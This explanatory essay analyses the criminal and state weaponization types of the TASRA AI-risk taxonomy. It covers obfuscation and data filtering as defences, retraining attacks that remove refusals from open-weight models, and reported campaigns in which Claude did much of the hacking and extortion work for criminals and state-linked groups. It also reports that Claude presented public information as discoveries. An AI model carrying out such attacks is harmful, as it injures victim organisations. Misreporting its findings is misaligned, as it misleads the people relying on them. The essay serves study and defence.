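# Criminal and state weaponization of AI in the TASRA taxonomy

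## What Types 5 and 6 are, and how they differ from accidents and indifference

*TASRA*, short for "A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", is a June 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. It sorts the harms that artificial intelligence could do to whole societies into six types, according to who created the technology and what they expected and intended. The last two types cover harm that the creators intend. Type 5, criminal weaponization, applies when those creators are not primarily state actors, and Type 6, state weaponization, applies when they act on behalf of a government body. The other four types cover harm for which nobody in particular is accountable, harm that surprises the creators, and harm that they foresee and tolerate.

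Critch and Russell define societal-scale harm as harm to a society as a whole, or harm to individuals and groups that is widespread enough, though they set no number of victims. They observe that most earlier research on dangers of this scale dealt with a single advanced system whose aims diverge from those of its makers. That leaves out a system that does exactly what its user wants when the user wants something terrible. Critch (2023) announced *TASRA* on an AI research forum and gave two reasons for writing it. Other researchers had called for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong, and Critch hoped to persuade people to use "logically exhaustive arguments" to find risks.

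The method comes from fault tree analysis in safety engineering. An engineer puts the event to avoid at the root and splits the ways it could happen with a test at each branch, such as whether a valve worked or whether the temperature was above a limit. If the answers at every branch cover all the possibilities, every way the event could happen leads to one of the tree's endpoints.

An exhaustive taxonomy is easy to make, as Critch and Russell concede. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but teach nothing. Critch and Russell chose to classify harms by accountability because they expect it to help people decide where to look for new risks and which policies might work. Given that aim, the taxonomy has a flaw if two cases of the same type call for quite different responses.

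### The five questions

The tree starts with a societal-scale harm caused by AI. Five yes-or-no questions follow, and the first "no" determines the type.

| Question about the creators | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
| Do they expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2, "bigger than expected" |
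| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3, "worse than expected" |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4, willful indifference |
| Are they primarily state actors? | Type 5, criminal weaponization (if yes: Type 6, state weaponization) |

Critch and Russell's example of Type 1 is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The questions that define the later types all presuppose creators with identifiable expectations, so harms without such creators can only be classified as Type 1. Type 2 includes laboratory leaks and unexpectedly addictive products. For Type 3, they imagine an email assistant that learns from users' feedback that people send more of its drafts when it makes them nervous about giving offence. After some years, a large part of the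 population has become distrustful, to the company's dismay.

The technology itself matters little to the classification. Suppose a program steers small delivery drones through city streets, and drones running it come down on crowds in several cities and kill hundreds of people. The same outcome could fall under different types, depending on the people behind the program.

Suppose a program that flies delivery drones causes harm. If two students wrote it for fun and shared it online with a few dozen hobbyists, not expecting a major impact, and courier firms across the world then adopted it, the harm is Type 2. If a delivery company wrote it to change how a whole country shops and tested it in good faith, but missed a fault that appears only when ice forms on the rotors, the harm is Type 3. If the company's engineers had reported that fault and the managers launched before Christmas anyway,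 it is Type 4. If a gang wrote the program to make drones dive at crowds, it is Type 5, and if an army did, it is Type 6.

The honest company and the reckless one may have shipped the same code, so an inspector could not distinguish Type 3 from Type 4 by the code alone. The inspector would also need memos, test reports and testimony, much as a court does when deciding whether a death was an accident.

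### Accepting harm and aiming at it

Critch and Russell illustrate willful indifference with a fictional firm, X-corp. Its automated testing system tries out product changes and keeps those that bring in users. These turn out to include changes that lead users to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but an outside auditor who cannot make sense of the system finds no fault, and the firm keeps growing. Nobody at X-corp intended to hurt users, but the managers had warnings and kept putting off acting on them because it was never convenient.

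A rough way to distinguish the managers of the reckless drone company from terrorists is to ask whether they would consider the project a failure if, by luck, nobody was harmed. The managers would be relieved, while the gang would go back to work on the program because it hadn't caused the harm they intended.

The test is harder to apply when harm is a means to money. In the tree diagram, Type 4 is harm as a side effect of a primary goal such as profit or influence, and profit is also an extortionist's primary goal. A gang that locks a hospital's files and demands a ransom might be happy to get the money without locking anything. But locking the files is how it gets paid, so the gang intends that harm. The answer to the fourth question therefore has to be "yes", or most crime for gain would count as Type 4, like pollution.

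This puts X-corp closer to weaponization than it first appears, since its growth also depended on its users' troubles. The firm stays in Type 4 because a search procedure found the scheme and no manager chose it. If a manager had read a clear report on the mechanism and ordered more of it, the case would be hard to classify as Type 4.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Critch and Russell propose countering indifference with industry norms, audits, and AI systems whose decisions people can interpret, so that a company can no longer ignore the harm it causes. These remedies assume an identifiable company with a reputation to lose. Critch and Russell propose technical barriers against criminals, chiefly program obfuscation (scrambling a program so that it is hard to reverse-engineer), and ways of reducing the incentives for war between powerful states.

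### Intent comes fourth

Suppose a man writes a self-spreading AI program to ruin only his former employer, but it gets loose and shuts down hospitals in a dozen countries. The program has a unified creator, so the answer to the first question is yes. Because he did not expect a major impact on society, the case is classified as Type 2, along with lab leaks and addictive apps, without reaching the question about intent.

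Placing the saboteur in Type 2 is a poor result by Critch and Russell's own standard of usefulness. For Type 2 they recommend professional ethics and systems that predict and limit their own impact, and a saboteur will adopt neither. Research on how programs spread might help with his misjudgment of scale, but the obvious responses to him (denying him the tools, catching him, and deterring the next saboteur) belong with Type 5.

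The third question has a similar effect on governments. It is about risk to *society*, whereas the fourth is about harm to *anyone*, and a creator can intend to harm someone without expecting a risk to society. An interior ministry might build a system to hunt down a few hundred dissidents and sincerely believe it will make the country safer. A defence ministry might be sure that its new weapon will deter war. Both expect a major impact, but neither expects a substantial risk to society, at least if "society" means their own. If the system then does widespread damage, it counts as Type 3, a well-meant intervention that went wrong. One could reply that the dissidents, or the enemy population, are society too, and that the ministry knows it is putting them at risk. Some of these cases would then count as Type 6, but this reply reads more into the third question than it contains.

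The tree is still exhaustive, because every question has only two answers and so every harm is assigned to some type. The order of the questions determines which type. Asking about intent first would put the saboteur in Type 5 and both ministries in Type 6. Those types would then include both attackers who wanted a catastrophe and attackers who caused one unintentionally, but that seems a smaller fault.

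Another solution is to drop the single path. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists the six types among other overviews of catastrophic risk and remarks that the choice of categories in this literature as a whole seems "fairly subjective". Chin instead describes each risk along seven separate dimensions, including intent, the entity that acts (human, AI or a combination) and whether the harm spills over to outsiders. The dimensions have no order, so the saboteur's act counts as intentional whatever scale he had in mind. However, none of the seven distinguishes criminal groups from governments.

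### Creators and users

All the questions in the tree are about the people who created the AI, but in Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5, the harm starts with an AI that someone else built. In their examples, someone repurposes an algorithm for piloting delivery drones to carry explosives, and someone alters the goal of a therapy algorithm so that it inflicts psychological trauma. They also ask how developers can prevent people from modifying AI systems for harmful purposes. In the diagram, however, the criminals "create" the AI, and "unexpected repurposing" of a research prototype appears under Type 2.

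One of the Type 2 stories includes people who cause harm deliberately. A social media company generates a large stock of artificial hate speech to train a filter, the stock leaks onto the internet, and people who want to incite hatred reuse the insults. Critch and Russell still classify the harm as Type 2 because the company did not expect it.

On one reading, "creator" means the original developer. The exploding delivery drone is then Type 2 if the drone company expected no major impact, Type 3 if it expected a major but harmless one, and Type 4 if it foresaw that bombers would use its drones and sold to them anyway. Type 5 covers only criminals who build their own AI. This reading follows the literal wording of the questions, but it excludes from Type 5 the only two concrete cases the paper offers for it.

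The other reading is that whoever changes a system becomes the creator of the changed system. There is some support for this in the text, since Critch and Russell mention modifications that depart from the likely intentions of a technology's "initial creators", which suggests that there can be later ones. On this reading, the altered therapy program fits Type 5 well. The drone fits less well, because the steering software may be as the company left it and only the cargo is new. A person who types a request into a commercial chatbot has modified nothing. Hackers who direct an off-the-shelf model in plain language are in this position, and whether Type 5 covers them depends on whether they count as creators.

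The broader reading is probably closer to the intended one, since TASRA lists "deliberate misuse" among its subjects. But it does not specify how much a person has to change, or whether mere use is enough.

One could also apply the five questions to each party in turn. For the same attack, a developer that ignored warnings would then be classed as Type 4 and the gang that bought its drones as Type 5. This has some appeal for a taxonomy of accountability, since both may well be to blame, but a harm would no longer have a single place in the tree.

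### "Criminal" as a remainder

The fifth question separates state actors from everybody else, and Critch and Russell label everybody else criminal. None of the questions is about the law, so Type 5 includes a rebel army fighting a dictator and a private company that intends harm in a country where no statute forbids it. The classification also depends heavily on the word "primarily". Someone who breaks into foreign networks for an intelligence service during the day and steals for personal profit at night moves between Type 6 and Type 5, though the tools and the victims may stay the same.

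Policing is hard to place in Type 6. The diagram lists law enforcement, along with war and civil war, as a setting where AI deployed by states can easily cause societal-scale harm. But suppose a police force builds a face-recognition system to find missing children, and it leads to thousands of wrongful arrests. Its creators intended no harm, so the system is classified as Type 4 at the latest and never reaches the fifth question. One might answer that policing does involve intended harm, because officers make arrests deliberately and an arrest is bad for the person arrested. If that is enough for a "yes" to the fourth question, many ordinary police tools become candidates for weaponization.

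Critch and Russell don't seem to take such a broad view. In one of their stories, police use a freely available prediction algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and employers use it to screen applicants. Together, these uses trap innocent people in unemployment and arrest. Critch and Russell classify this story as Type 1. It seems best to read the mention of law enforcement as shorthand for police forces that intend to hurt people.

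### Where others draw the line

Two cases are enough to compare the alternatives. In one, a gang buys delivery drones and loads them with explosives. In the other, a ministry builds a drone to kill.

Eight years before TASRA, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which classifies dangerous systems by the cause of the danger (on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, or from the system's own self-modification) and by whether it arises before or after deployment. The gang's drones are dangerous on purpose after deployment, a category that also includes systems corrupted by hackers and systems ordered to do something illegal. The ministry's drone is dangerous on purpose before deployment, as are computer viruses. Critch and Russell object that this scheme assumes that a system's creators share a single intention, and so is not exhaustive.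 The objection is fair, and they address it with Type 1. But they also dropped the distinction by timing, which would have settled the question of creators and users. Yampolskiy has no separate category for states, and he considers it an important open problem how to tell a malevolent AI from a slightly more effective weapon.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticize the habit of dividing all risks into accidents and misuse. They argue that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, the careless engineer or the malicious person. They add a structural perspective, which concerns the pressures that make harm likely whoever is in charge. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilization and, on one prominent interpretation, contributed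 to the outbreak of war without anyone misusing the railways.

Type 6 harms can also have structural causes. The ministry may be building its drone only because it fears that a rival will build one first, in which case the danger would remain much the same even if the ministry changed its mind. Structural causes fit most naturally in Type 1, but the tree places a harm there only if no unified group created the technology. The ministry is a unified group, so its weapon falls under "state weaponization", a label that leaves out the rival's role.

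*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, where "using" explicitly includes asking, modifying and deploying. The gang's attack is therefore misuse, and there is no need to settle who created what. The ministry's drone is not misuse, because the developer and user want the same thing, and the same is true of a criminal group that trains its own model for its own attacks. The definition therefore covers exactly the cases that the narrow reading of Type 5 excludes, and vice versa. This choice makes sense for a company asking what it can do about its own models. The paper groups risks by the kind of countermeasure they need, and states that its four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) are neither exhaustive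 nor mutually exclusive.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), which had Russell among its senior advisers, divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines misuse as any deliberate use of AI to cause harm, regardless of the developer's intent, so in principle both drones qualify. Bengio and colleagues subdivide misuse by what the attackers do, such as cyberattacks or manipulation, and treat criminals and state-linked groups side by side. They too make no claim that the categories are exhaustive or mutually exclusive, so an incident may fit more than one or none.

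The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks collected from other people's frameworks. Its overview page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the total as more than 1,700. *The AI risk repository* (2024) starts from Yampolskiy's scheme and ends with three variables: the entity that causes the risk, its intent, and the timing. It defines a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Types 5 and 6 meet that definition, with humans as the entity. Taken literally, the definition also covers Type 4, since X-corp's managers or the reckless drone company could expect the harm while pursuing profits. A separate list of domains has a heading for malicious actors, where one entry covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, including lethal autonomous weapons, without separating criminals from states.

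## The scene-description tool: the paper's defence against criminal misuse

Critch and Russell tell short fictional stories for Types 1 to 4 but none for Type 5, because they think it is easy to imagine what people looking to cause trouble would do with AI. Apart from one sentence on the exploding drones and the altered therapy algorithm, they discuss how to protect a released system against harmful modification. Their one example is a tool that describes pictures.

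### Building the protected tool

The tool is a program, D, that takes an image of a scene and returns a paragraph describing it. Its developers want to release it without helping anyone target or study individuals, so they want it to refuse pictures that contain a person and digitally altered pictures.

The developers could train a new version, D′, on data without such pictures and hope that it describes them badly. Critch and Russell call this naive. A model that learns to describe benches, dogs and bicycles may well describe a woman on a bicycle adequately too, since learned functions can generalize beyond their training data. If training is very expensive, the developers also can't keep retraining until they get a version that describes only those pictures badly.

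Critch and Russell prefer to leave D as it is and train a second, simpler program A, which returns "true" if a scene is acceptable and "false" if it isn't. A short program called SD, for "safe descriptor", combines the two:

- If A(scene) is true, SD returns D(scene).
- Otherwise, SD returns the words "unacceptable scene".

This works as long as nobody can take SD apart. But a hacker who has the compiled file might find the part that runs D and call it directly, skipping the check. The developers therefore pass SD through an obfuscation function, Ob, and release only the result, Ob(SD). It gives the same output as SD for every input, but its code is so scrambled that nobody can easily separate D from A. Software companies have long used improvised obfuscation to protect their intellectual property, and attackers have eventually broken it. Critch and Russell want a method with a mathematical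 proof of security, and their candidate is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO.

Even a perfect Ob would protect the therapy algorithm better than the drones. It would stop anyone from changing the algorithm's goal, but a bomber could use a drone without modifying its steering software, and a checker inside that software could not detect the cargo.

### What the guarantee covers

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing except what people can learn by running it. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box obfuscation. Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve it for all programs. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes iO as the weaker goal that their result did not rule out.

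The definition of iO concerns pairs of programs. Take two programs P₀ and P₁ that have the same size and return the same output for every input. One might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1, with some padding to make the lengths equal. Ob is an indistinguishability obfuscator if Ob(P) always computes the same function as P and no feasible test T can tell which of the two programs went in:

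|Pr(T(Ob(P₀)) = 1) − Pr(T(Ob(P₁)) = 1)| ≤ ε

Here T is any efficient algorithm that outputs 0 or 1, and ε is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the developers raise the security setting.

This definition does not require hiding D, as an extreme case from *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) shows. An obfuscator with unlimited time could go through all circuits of a given size in a fixed order and output the first one that computes the right function. Two equivalent programs would then produce the same circuit, which satisfies the definition perfectly. But if that circuit happened to consist of a checker followed by a describer, a hacker could still cut off the checker.

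Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is also a "best-possible" one, so Ob(SD) reveals no more than any other program of the same size and function would. Ob(SD) is therefore safe if some program of SD's size gives exactly SD's answers but contains no information about how to describe people. Any attack that extracted descriptions of people from Ob(SD) would also have to work on the obfuscated version of that program, where there is nothing to extract.

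It is doubtful that such a program exists, for the same reason that Critch and Russell reject D′. If learning to describe ordinary scenes brings much of the ability to describe people, then every program of that size that describes ordinary scenes well may have that ability too.

Ob(SD) also reproduces A's mistakes, and people who run it at home can try as many pictures as they like with nobody watching. Obfuscation hinders the audits that Critch and Russell recommend to counter willful indifference. An auditor would have to get the unobfuscated SD from the developers, and would then need proof that it matched the released program.

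### Efficiency

Critch and Russell conceded in 2023 that iO was too inefficient to be practical, and asked whether researchers could make it faster for programs that matter to AI, such as neural networks. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026) still describes iO as "far from practical".

The few measurements come from toy programs. Apon, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, obfuscated a program that singles out one secret 16-bit input from all others. This took about 7 hours on a 32-core machine and produced 31 gigabytes, and evaluating the result took another 3 hours. Cryptanalysts later found attacks on the mathematical tool behind this obfuscation. Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, is now working on an implementation that uses different mathematics. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps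 Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter that accompanied an interview with the team, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over 6 hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so anyone could list everything it does in a 16-row table.

The team's working code also left out much of the full construction. According to Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, the code encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, handled only linear operations in its encrypted computation, and used parameters that might be less secure than assumed.

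The estimates for the complete Diamond iO scheme are far worse. Suegami and colleagues made one step at least 2^118 times faster than in earlier work, and that step now accounts for less than 10^−31 percent of the estimated time to run the obfuscated program once. If the step took only a nanosecond, the whole run would take more than 10^24 seconds, or about two million times the age of the universe.

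A network that describes pictures is even further off. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in image recognition, contains about 1.2 million bits, and a typical network performs billions of operations on it. PSE's roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026 and called this the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale".

The length of the obfuscated program is less of an obstacle, at least in theory. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, a 2025 conference paper by Jain, Jin and colleagues, gives a construction whose output is less than twice as long as the original program, for a large class of useful programs. This result does not cover running time. The paper also shows how to obfuscate only the secret part of some programs, which saves a great deal when that part is small. In SD, however, the secret part is D, which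 is nearly the whole program.

A better prospect for neural networks is to obfuscate something much smaller than the network. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, propose a single obfuscated circuit that would let people process private data on the Ethereum blockchain. Their idea could be adapted to SD roughly as follows:

1. The developers publish D's parameters in encrypted form, using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute with data that they cannot read.
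2. The user's computer runs SD on the encrypted parameters. This yields an encrypted answer and a short proof that the computer carried out every step, including the check by A.
3. The obfuscated circuit, which contains the decryption key, verifies the proof and unlocks that answer and nothing else.

The obfuscated circuit could then stay small no matter how large D was. But the network itself would have to run under encryption, which is very slow, and Suegami and Bottazzi say that one of the pieces still missing is a practical way to prove that such a computation was correct.

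### Assumptions

Critch and Russell also asked whether iO could rest on more secure cryptographic assumptions. A security proof in this field shows that anyone who can break the scheme can also solve a particular mathematical problem, so the proof is only as convincing as the evidence that the problem is hard.

Much of the answer to Critch and Russell's question already existed when they asked it. The work on iO that they cite dates from 2016 to 2018, but in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai announced a construction of iO from well-founded assumptions. The cryptographer Yuval Ishai told Quanta Magazine (2020) that the assumptions would stand, barring a really surprising development. One assumption is that large systems of linear equations are hard to solve when small errors have been added to the results, a problem called learning with errors. Another concerns elliptic curves with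 a special operation called a pairing. The construction also needs a second kind of noisy equation, and very simple pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the secret seed.

A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve part, so cryptographers are looking for a version without it. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main pressing question in the field is whether iO that withstands quantum computers exists. All current candidates based on lattices, the structures behind learning with errors, rely on new and non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. Diamond iO is one of these candidates.

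In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false. As *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains, the hypothesis was about Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula with n variables. It held that the worst-case time to solve this problem grows exponentially with n. For 3-SAT, the standard form of the problem, there is now an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) grows more slowly than n.

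Refuting the exponential time hypothesis does not by itself refute the assumptions behind iO. Cryptographers who assume "subexponential" hardness require only that an attack take at least 2^(n^c) steps, for some c between 0 and 1. With c = ½ and n equal to one million, that is 2^1,000 steps. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/log n) steps would have refuted the hypothesis, but for the same n it needs about 2^50,000. The hypothesis was also about the hardest formulas of each size, while cryptography depends on randomly generated problems. The refutation is most relevant to the simple pseudorandom generators used in iO, because recovering the seed is itself a satisfiability problem. A faster algorithm for that problem might force developers to choose larger seeds.

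kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that researchers in Bochum have published a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, the problem that protects many digital signatures. The curves in Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction were already open to subexponential attacks, because the pairing lets an attacker translate the problem into one about finite fields, where such algorithms have existed for decades.

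On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so outsiders cannot infer anything about Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction from the announcement. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, several of which rely on problems related to learning with errors.

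The announcement bears more directly on Critch and Russell's reason for asking. They hoped that firmer assumptions would make it less likely that future AI systems could break iO. AI companies testing their models have now found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. A website owner can respond by switching to another algorithm, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do with their own systems in the first half of 2027. The developers of the scene describer could not do the same for copies of Ob(SD) already in circulation, so anyone who had kept a copy could wait until somebody found a way to break it.

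### Servers and open weights

A developer can protect SD without obfuscation by keeping it on its own server. The user sends a picture, the server runs A and D, and only the text comes back. Users have no file to take apart, and the developers can correct A as soon as they notice a mistake and see what each account requests. Chin lists several measures against intentional harm, including know-your-customer checks and the detection and disruption of malicious use, which are both much easier with this arrangement. Chin also lists stronger model security, which matters because a thief who copies D's parameters gets D without A.

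This reduces users' privacy because they have to send their pictures to a company. Criminals and state groups have also misused hosted models despite the checks. Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter that uses much less computation than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Developers lose even these checks when they release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A user can delete a separate checker such as A, and can retrain the model to undo any refusals its developers trained into it. Researchers have therefore tried to make the parameters resist retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their safeguards survived hundreds of retraining steps, but Qi and colleagues found later that year that small changes to the retraining procedure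 could defeat such defences.

A stronger defence has come from leaving material out of the training data, the approach that Critch and Russell dismissed in the case of D′. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of such text. That was over ten times better than earlier defences, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

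The two results are compatible because a describer can probably work out how to describe a person from everything else it has learned, while a language model cannot easily work out detailed facts about a pathogen from texts on other subjects. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering is also a poor fit for skills that are mostly useful, such as programming, because few people would want a model that had never seen code, even though it would be no help to a hacker.

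## Hacking with commercial AI models: criminals and state groups

A hacker can get programming help from a commercial AI model by opening an account and lying about what the work is for, without having to steal or retrain a model. Two customers of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did this in 2025. One was a criminal who wanted money, and the other, according to Anthropic, was a group working for the Chinese state.

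### The extortionist

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a lone criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Within about a month, the campaign had potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic gives the ransom demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one place and as occasionally more than $500,000 in another. It does not say whether anybody paid.

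Claude helped choose which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Anthropic gave no percentage for the model's share of the work, but later said that humans had still been directing the campaign.

Anthropic banned the accounts, which ended Claude's part in the campaign. It also began building an automated detector for similar activity and shared technical details with partners. None of this recovered the stolen data, and Anthropic mentioned no arrest.

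### The spies and the disputed percentage

Anthropic detected the other campaign in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group sought intelligence and targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them.

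Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People picked the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided which data to keep. Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Over ten days Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and brought in the authorities. There were signs that the group had already passed its access to other teams, so the spying may well have continued without Claude.

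Experts immediately questioned the percentage. Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, was sceptical and wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign. But she also pointed out that outsiders could not tell how often humans had stepped in, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, the computer scientist Murray (2025) complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have entered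 their systems.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop in response that the company shares such indicators privately. He conceded that humans had built the framework that gave Claude its tasks, which was the hardest part of the system, and that they had to review the model's findings before it went on to the next stage. Klein called the operation "not fully automatic" but thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

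These positions are mostly compatible, because the percentage depends on what one counts. Anthropic estimated the percentage from the pace and volume of activity, and it covers only tactical work. If programmers spent months on the framework and operators then spent minutes on each target, the model's share of the work would be very high per target but much lower for the whole project. The percentage also doesn't measure the quality of the work. Claude supplied passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so someone had to check its output, and Murray suspects that this helps to explain the low success rate.

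There is less public evidence for the attribution to China. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in it in a statement reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker*. Klein said that the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese groups, that their targets would interest the Ministry of State Security, and that they worked office hours and took weekends off. He said there was other evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted the US government to notice. They may simply have chosen Claude because it was the best tool they could get.

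### The two cases in the decision tree

If Anthropic is the creator in *TASRA*'s questions, neither case can be Type 5 or Type 6, because Anthropic did not intend the harm. By November 2025 the company expected such attacks to spread. In its own report, it asked why it should keep releasing models that make them possible, and answered that defenders need the same abilities. If Anthropic therefore expected a substantial risk to society, the hacking is Type 4, willful indifference. None of the five questions is about precautions, so a developer that foresees misuse gets the same classification whether or not it tries to prevent it. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards make the remaining risk less than substantial, which would move the cases to Type 3.

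Treating the users as creators works better for the spies than for the extortionist. The spies built a system in which Claude was one component, so they can reasonably be called its creators. The extortionist gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which is not much more than using it.

Even then, the questions that come before intent keep both cases out of the criminal and state weaponization types, as they did for the saboteur and the two ministries. The extortionist probably didn't expect a major impact on society, so his campaign is Type 2. The spies are unlikely to have seen a risk to their own society, which suggests Type 3.

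Both cases also probably fall short of societal-scale harm, since 17 organisations and a handful of break-ins seem too few. Many similar attacks might be enough.

### How many attacks there are

The security writer Daniel Miessler keeps a public list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), of reported attacks in which attackers used AI or credibly appear to have used it. It had 289 entries on 17 November 2026.

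| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

In the remaining cases, AI only assisted a human, for example by imitating a company director's voice on the phone. The last column includes attacks that AI carried out semi-autonomously. AI ran only 25 of the attacks in the list on its own.

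Miessler counts published reports, so part of the growth may come from companies looking harder and publishing more. The share of attacks that AI helped to carry out rose from 16 percent in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026. That rise is harder to explain this way, though an attack by an AI agent is also more likely to make the news. Miessler grades 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, and 201 of the 289 cases rely on a single independent publisher.

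Anthropic can see attacks that nobody has reported, but only when the attackers use its models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and how much damage was done or possible. The share of accounts scored medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second.

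Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of this. They also chose the 832 accounts because they had enough detail to analyse them, so the accounts are a poor basis for estimates about hackers in general. Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 69 percent used Claude to help develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. Miessler's figures for 2026 suggest AI plays a much larger role in live attacks, but he counts operations that someone thought worth publishing, whereas the 832 are banned accounts whose users may never have attacked anyone.

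Neither source gives a total for money lost, services interrupted or people affected, so we cannot tell from their numbers whether AI-assisted hacking is already a societal-scale harm, though the numbers do make it plausible that it will become one.

That would create another problem for the taxonomy. Each attack in a crime wave can be too small for Type 5, while the combined harm falls under Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, because hundreds of unconnected hackers are not a unified group. The model's developer could be counted as the unified group, but then intent to harm would again be missing.

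### When skill no longer identifies the attacker

Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. In the study of banned accounts, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it explains about 8 percent of the variation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, goes further and concludes that state hackers and criminals now have the same advanced capabilities and differ mainly in intent. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers).

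Its criminal example is a set of hackers it describes as suspected members of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. At an airline, the hackers reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. These operations more plausibly reach societal scale than the 2025 extortion campaign did.

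A Russian espionage operation used similar methods. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and other European government bodies, embassies and defence companies, and the actor was particularly interested in military drones. AI agents ran much of the operation, including maintaining its tools, while people chose the individual targets.

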